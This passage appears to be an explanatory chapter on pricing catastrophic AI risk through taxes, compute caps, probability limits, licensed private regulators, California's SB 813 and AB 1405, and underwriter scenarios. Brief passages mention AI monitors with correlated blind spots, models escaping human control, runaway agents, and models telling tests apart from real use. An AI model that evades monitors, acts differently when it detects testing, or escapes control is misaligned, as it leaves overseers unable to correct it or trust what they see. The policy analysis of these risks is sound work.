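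No bond could pay for human extinction. Its coupon would not reveal the danger either, because extinction would make safe assets just as worthless, so investors would not demand extra interest for that risk. Trout acknowledges that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks, meaning they could not pay the damages. But a government could still collect a fee before training begins, and a developer could reduce that fee by making its model safer. For extinction risk, the fee would simply be a tax, because the government could not compensate victims.

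## Taxes, licensed private regulators and better risk estimates

A government can tax developers for the risk they create without promising to compensate anyone. Developers would pay the tax before any disaster, as they would an indemnity fee, but someone would have to estimate the risk to set the rate. Other proposals limit the risk directly, have licensed companies measure it, or try to improve the estimates.

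### A tax on a training run

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that taxes could correct externalities. The ideal rate, Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, explain, equals the harm that one more unit of the taxed activity does to other people. For a rare disaster, that is:

tax per unit = added chance of disaster × size of the harm

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10²⁷ calculations that has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the danger is proportional to computing, the tax is $1 million for every 10²⁴ calculations. The table shows how the tax changes with the estimate, and what the developer would do if the run were worth $2 billion to it before tax.

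| Estimated chance of disaster | Tax per 10²⁴ calculations | Tax on the whole run | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100,000 | $100 million | Train |
| 0.1% | $1 million | $1 billion | Train |
| 1% | $10 million | $10 billion | Cancel |

Informed forecasters' estimates differ by more than the hundredfold range in this table. If the government used 0.01% and the true figure was 1%, the developer would go ahead and society would lose $8 billion on average. If the government used 1% and the true figure was 0.01%, the developer would cancel a run worth $1.9 billion more than its expected harm. Undertaxing is the worse error here, but overtaxing would be worse if the run were worth $9 billion.

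A tax on computing power, like an indemnity fee based on it, would not reward precautions. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) instead proposes a tax equal to an AI system's revenue multiplied by its degree of misalignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how far the system departs from what humanity wants. The tax would range from nothing for a perfectly aligned system to all revenue for a completely misaligned one. There is no agreed way to measure that score. A model still in testing has no revenue, so its developer would owe nothing however dangerous the tests were.

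Governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, and could spend the revenue on inspectors. The US Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while many other bills need a larger one. Developers might pass a tax on to customers, but Faivre and Cen point out that higher prices also reduce demand for the harmful activity. They are more worried that companies will move their computing to another country.

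Most of the taxes that American politicians have proposed or passed are not designed to price AI risk. Senator Bernie Sanders wants large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of shares to start a public investment fund, and Virginia's legislators approved a tax on data centres' electricity use. Neither would charge a developer more for a model that was more likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Tax relief for safety work

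A government could also reward precautions. Faivre and Cen give the example of tax credits for companies that meet safety benchmarks.

The developer in the earlier example would save only $0.5 billion by taking the $3 billion safety measure, so it would need a tax credit of at least $2.5 billion, or 83% of the cost. The credit would be worthwhile for the public, whose expected loss would fall by $5 billion. An ordinary tax deduction would be too small, since deducting $3 billion from taxable profit saves $630 million at the federal rate of 21%. A developer that makes no profit, such as Anthropic, would gain nothing immediately from either one unless the government paid the credit in cash.

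With a tax credit for safety research, taxpayers pay for precautions, but the developer still bears the same small share of the remaining risk. The credit therefore does nothing to stop the developer from releasing a model that society would be better off without. Companies would also have a reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety research, so the tax authority would need people who could tell the difference.

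### When a cap does better than a tax

Instead of taxing computing power, a regulator could limit how much of it a developer may use. *Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by Martin Weitzman, who later proved the dismal theorem, compares these two approaches. A regulator that sets a tax knows what each unit will cost companies but not how many they will use, while one that sets a cap knows the most they can use but not what complying will cost them.

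Suppose computing comes in large units. The first is worth either $8 billion or $12 billion to a developer, with equal odds, and each further unit is worth $1 billion less than the one before. The developer knows which case applies, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator can either tax each unit at $4.5 billion or limit the developer to six.

The better choice depends on how the harm grows. It might grow steadily, with every unit adding $4.5 billion of expected harm. Or the first six units might be harmless and each later one might add $20 billion, perhaps because larger models can escape human control. The table compares each policy with the best possible outcome.

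| | Units used if the first is worth $8 billion | Units used if the first is worth $12 billion | Average loss, steady harm | Average loss, sudden harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $4.5 billion | 4 | 8 | $0 | $18 billion |
| Cap of six units | 6 | 6 | $2 billion | $0 |

The tax works perfectly when harm is steady, because the developer uses a unit only if it is worth more than the harm it does. When harm is sudden, the tax either deters the developer from using two safe units or lets it use two very dangerous ones. Raising the tax to $6.5 billion would stop the use of the dangerous units but deter the use of more safe ones, and the average loss would still be $9 billion.

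Weitzman's formula for the tax's advantage, when values and harms change at a constant rate, is:

advantage of a tax = σ² × (c − h) ÷ 2c²

Here σ measures the regulator's uncertainty about what computing is worth to the developer, c is how fast the value of each extra unit falls, and h is how fast the harm from each extra unit rises. In the steady case, σ is 2, c is 1 and h is 0, which gives the $2 billion in the table. If the harm rises faster than the value falls (h > c), the result is negative and a cap does better.

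This supports a cap on AI only if AI becomes dangerous past some threshold and the regulator knows roughly where that threshold is. In Weitzman's basic model, uncertainty about the harm favours neither policy, because the same mistaken estimate would produce both a bad tax and a bad cap. If danger began after four units instead of six, the cap in the example would allow two dangerous units.

A cap on computing would also go out of date. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball estimated that AI algorithms were becoming about 400% more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could get the same result a year later with a fifth of the computing. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap just to hold capabilities steady.

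### Limits on the probability of disaster

Aviation and nuclear regulators limit the probability of an accident as well as the size or design of a machine. For large airliners, the usual standard for a failure likely to destroy the aircraft is a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per year.

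If a frontier developer had to keep the probability of a $1 trillion disaster within the nuclear figure, the expected loss would be at most $100 million a year, compared with $10 billion at the 1% probability used earlier. As with other safety rules, the developer would pay nothing for the risk that remained.

Aircraft engineers can estimate very small probabilities by combining the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. A developer could try the same with two programs that monitor an AI agent and each miss one dangerous action in 1,000. Together they would miss one in a million if their errors were independent. But if both programs ran on the same model, they would probably miss many of the same actions, and together they might miss close to one in 1,000.

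Testing can supply some of the missing evidence. A developer that ran about 30,000 trials without a failure could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 10,000 per trial. Running that many trials is practical for software, but they would have to resemble real use closely enough that the model did not distinguish the two. The probability of disaster per year also depends on how people use the model and on whether anything else stops the damage, so it can't be read directly from the failure rate per trial.

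### Regulators that developers must hire

Legislators may know what result they want without knowing how to achieve it. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that they set the result and leave the methods to private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, an AI company that such a system would regulate.

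The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license several private regulators that could show their methods achieved that outcome, and require every developer to hire one. Each private regulator would write detailed rules, monitor the developers that hired it and, if the government allowed it, impose fines. Officials would audit the results and could suspend or revoke a private regulator's licence.

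Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but all would have to meet the government's safety standard. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract engineers and investment that public agencies can't. They also think this system is more democratic than letting industry write its own standards, because elected governments would decide how much risk to accept. A private regulator could hold licences in several countries, which might spare developers some duplicate inspections, but each country could still reject a regulator whose methods it distrusted.

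Their example for frontier models concerns biological weapons. The government would announce a deadline for developers to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which would try to make their models do something dangerous so that the developers could fix the weaknesses. A panel of experts would license companies whose tests justified "high confidence" that attackers could not use the model to produce certain toxins. The panel would decide what counted as high confidence and tighten the requirement as it learned more.

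The proposal has a gap for rare disasters. Officials can compare private regulators' records by counting car accidents, but they can't count biological attacks that didn't happen, so the panel would have to judge the quality of the tests instead of the outcome. The government would still rely on expert opinion about a rare disaster, as it would when setting a tax.

The government also has to decide how to reward private regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a regulatory market and assumes that one government sets these incentives and can make every developer use a regulator. Even then, a bounty for each violation caught could backfire, because a regulator whose customers behaved well would earn nothing. The regulator would have a better reason to prevent violations if the government paid it steadily and stopped paying after it missed one.

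### Ball's voluntary version

Ball would let developers choose whether to take part. Government-approved private bodies would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from damages claims when customers misused their models. He would certify whole companies instead of individual models, because developers update models constantly and a company's research practices also matter. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards against competing by lowering their standards.

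The value of the legal protection limits how much safety the scheme can require. If the earlier developer's 1% chance of disaster came entirely from misuse, its expected damages would be $1 billion a year. It might accept safety requirements costing up to $1 billion a year in exchange for full protection, but would refuse certification if it required the $3 billion measure. Victims of smaller accidents could also lose compensation that the developer was able to pay. Victims of the largest disasters would lose less, since the developer could pay for only a fraction of the damage anyway.

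Ball's proposal seems most useful where victims would struggle to win in court, because developers in those cases would accept real inspections in exchange for protection from weak claims. But these developers would also have the least reason to join.

### What California enacted

California considered a similar exchange. In April 2025, its bill SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by models that a state-designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records another early version, which would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators removed both protections before the governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

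The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets AI developers choose whether to hire "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for these auditors. It must also work out how to suspend or remove them for conflicts of interest, poor documentation or weak cybersecurity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

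The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must join a public register from January 2029. Auditors must explain the limits of each audit, including any evidence they could not obtain, and keep records for ten years. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register or refer them to the attorney general.

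Neither law requires an auditor to estimate the probability or cost of a disaster. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited, not to insurers or investors. These laws could make future audits more trustworthy, but they do not put a price on risk or require developers to buy the audits that would help to price it.

### Paying the person who judges you

Before 2008, banks paid the credit-rating agencies that judged their securities, and they could switch to a different agency. Developers would have similar power over private regulators.

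Suppose a private regulator earns $20 million a year from each of five developers. If it rejects one developer's model, it may lose that customer to a more lenient rival. If it approves a dangerous model and the government finds out, it loses its licence and the full $100 million. Approving the model is therefore more profitable unless the chance of discovery is above 20%. Officials might well discover that a regulator had ignored frequent, visible failures, but they would be much less likely to notice that it had accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe instead of 0.1%.

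Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat that a private regulator could lose its licence, and would let governments limit each regulator's market share so that several could survive. But they also want developers to be able to switch regulators easily, which helps developers shop for a lenient one.

California's laws remove some of the most obvious conflicts of interest. SB 813 lets the audited company pay a market rate but forbids any payment that depends on the result. AB 1405 stops auditors from assessing their own work or seeking a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would also have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Under both laws, an auditor can still lose next year's contract after an unwelcome report. A state could prevent this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all developers.

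### Writing disasters before pricing them

Every design so far depends on knowing what might go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that analysts of frontier AI can't yet list the possible disasters, let alone give their odds. They propose a process with three steps:

1. One group writes detailed scenarios of disasters that have never happened, including what causes each one and what might limit the damage.
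2. Insurance underwriters estimate the probability of each scenario and the losses it would cause.
3. Decision-makers combine the results into a few summary figures.

The groups then repeat the process, using what they have learned to revise old scenarios and write new ones.

Terrorism insurance provides a partial precedent. In one exercise under the federal terrorism programme, insurers had to estimate their likely losses if a car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. They were given the quantity of radioactive caesium, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind. They did not have to estimate how likely the attack was, which is the harder question for AI.

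The table shows what underwriters might produce for three hypothetical AI disasters.

| Scenario | Annual probability | Loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway agents disable payment systems for a week | 1% | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Criminals use a stolen model to black out several states | 0.2% | $200 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Terrorists use a model to create and spread a virus | 0.01% | $16 trillion | $1.6 billion |
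| Total | | | $2.5 billion |

An analyst who relied only on past events would put the total at zero. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones.

Detailed scenarios can also correct exaggerated fears. For the virus scenario, the underwriters might consider four steps: the terrorists obtain a model without safeguards, get a usable design from it, make the virus, and release it before anyone stops them. If each step has a 10% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the whole scenario has a one in 10,000 chance. Someone who disagrees can say which step seems wrong, and a safeguard that halves the chance of any one step halves the overall chance.

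The paper's mathematical model supports keeping the writers and underwriters independent, and there are also good practical reasons to do so. People who have spent weeks on a vivid story may come to find it too plausible. Underwriters who chose the scenarios might prefer events for which they already had data and leave out the unfamiliar disasters that the exercise is meant to find. The groups can still exchange results between rounds without sharing responsibility for the first estimate.

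Much uncertainty would remain. If the underwriters changed the virus scenario's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, the total would rise from $2.5 billion to $16.9 billion, and they would have no claims data to check which probability was right. Some scenarios may overlap, so adding them together could count the same disaster twice. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the process can't remove the deepest uncertainty, because nobody knows how many disasters the writers have failed to imagine.

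This process shows the reasoning behind many probabilities, while the Bayesian truth serum rewards experts for honest opinions about one. The process seems more useful for deciding which precautions to study first than for setting an exact tax.

### Disclosure, audits and purchasing

Investors and customers could put pressure on developers without a new tax or regulator if they had information that let them compare developers. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) want developers to disclose standard facts such as their use of computing power, their models' intended behaviour and the results of adversarial tests. Independent auditors could check trade secrets in private and publish only their conclusions.

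They express an investment's value to someone who dislikes risk as:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − (aversion to risk × standard deviation of returns)

Suppose two AI projects each have an expected return of $100 million, but the first has a standard deviation of $20 million and the second $60 million. An investor with a risk aversion of 0.5, who subtracts half the standard deviation from the expected return, would value the first at $90 million and the second at $70 million. Better disclosure could show investors this difference in risk and steer money towards the more predictable project.

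The formula is much less sensitive to a rare disaster. An additional, independent one-in-10,000 chance of losing another $1 billion reduces the second project's value by only about $0.5 million. Tomei and colleagues also note that the expected return normally leaves out harm to other people, so investors would not price that harm even with perfect disclosure.

Customers can have more influence. If contracts worth $4 billion in profit required the $3 billion safety measure, the developer would adopt it. Private customers mainly want a product that works and does not expose them to lawsuits. A government can also demand protection for the public, because it represents many of the people who would suffer in a disaster. But a developer with enough private customers could refuse the government's terms.

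Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society. Their proposals are best suited to ordinary failures, which customers can notice and auditors can test for.

### Who answers for a wrong number

The designs differ in who estimates the danger and in what that person or organisation loses by getting it wrong.

| Design | Who supplies the number | Who checks it | If the danger is greater than estimated |
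|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective tax | Legislators and their advisers | Tax officials can check the computing used, but not the odds | The developer pays too little and trains too much |
| Safety tax credit | The developer reports its spending and test results | Tax officials and technical experts | Taxpayers may have bought a weak precaution |
| Cap on computing | The regulator | Inspectors check only whether developers obey | Dangerous models remain legal |
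| Limit on probability | The regulator sets it and the developer estimates its own risk | The regulator | An unsafe model passes until someone finds the error |
| Regulatory market | The government sets the outcome and private regulators measure it | The government | The private regulator may lose its licence |
| Ball's certification | Private bodies set and assess the standard | The government | Some victims of misuse can't claim damages |
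| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to supply one | The state oversees the auditors | The auditor may lose its status if it broke the rules |
| *Dark Speculation* | Underwriters | Decision-makers and later rounds of estimates | Precautions are too weak |
| Disclosure and procurement | The developer | Auditors, investors and customers | Investors may sue and customers may leave |

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, but most of the people in the second column would not. For disasters that the financial system would survive, a government could require the underwriters to sell a small amount of cover at the odds they gave. An underwriter who gave a scenario a 0.1% chance per year would have to offer $100 million of cover for $100,000. If she privately thought the chance was 1%, she would expect to pay $1 million in claims, so understating the risk would lose her money. She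 could still overstate the risk without losing money unless she also had to buy cover at the same price.
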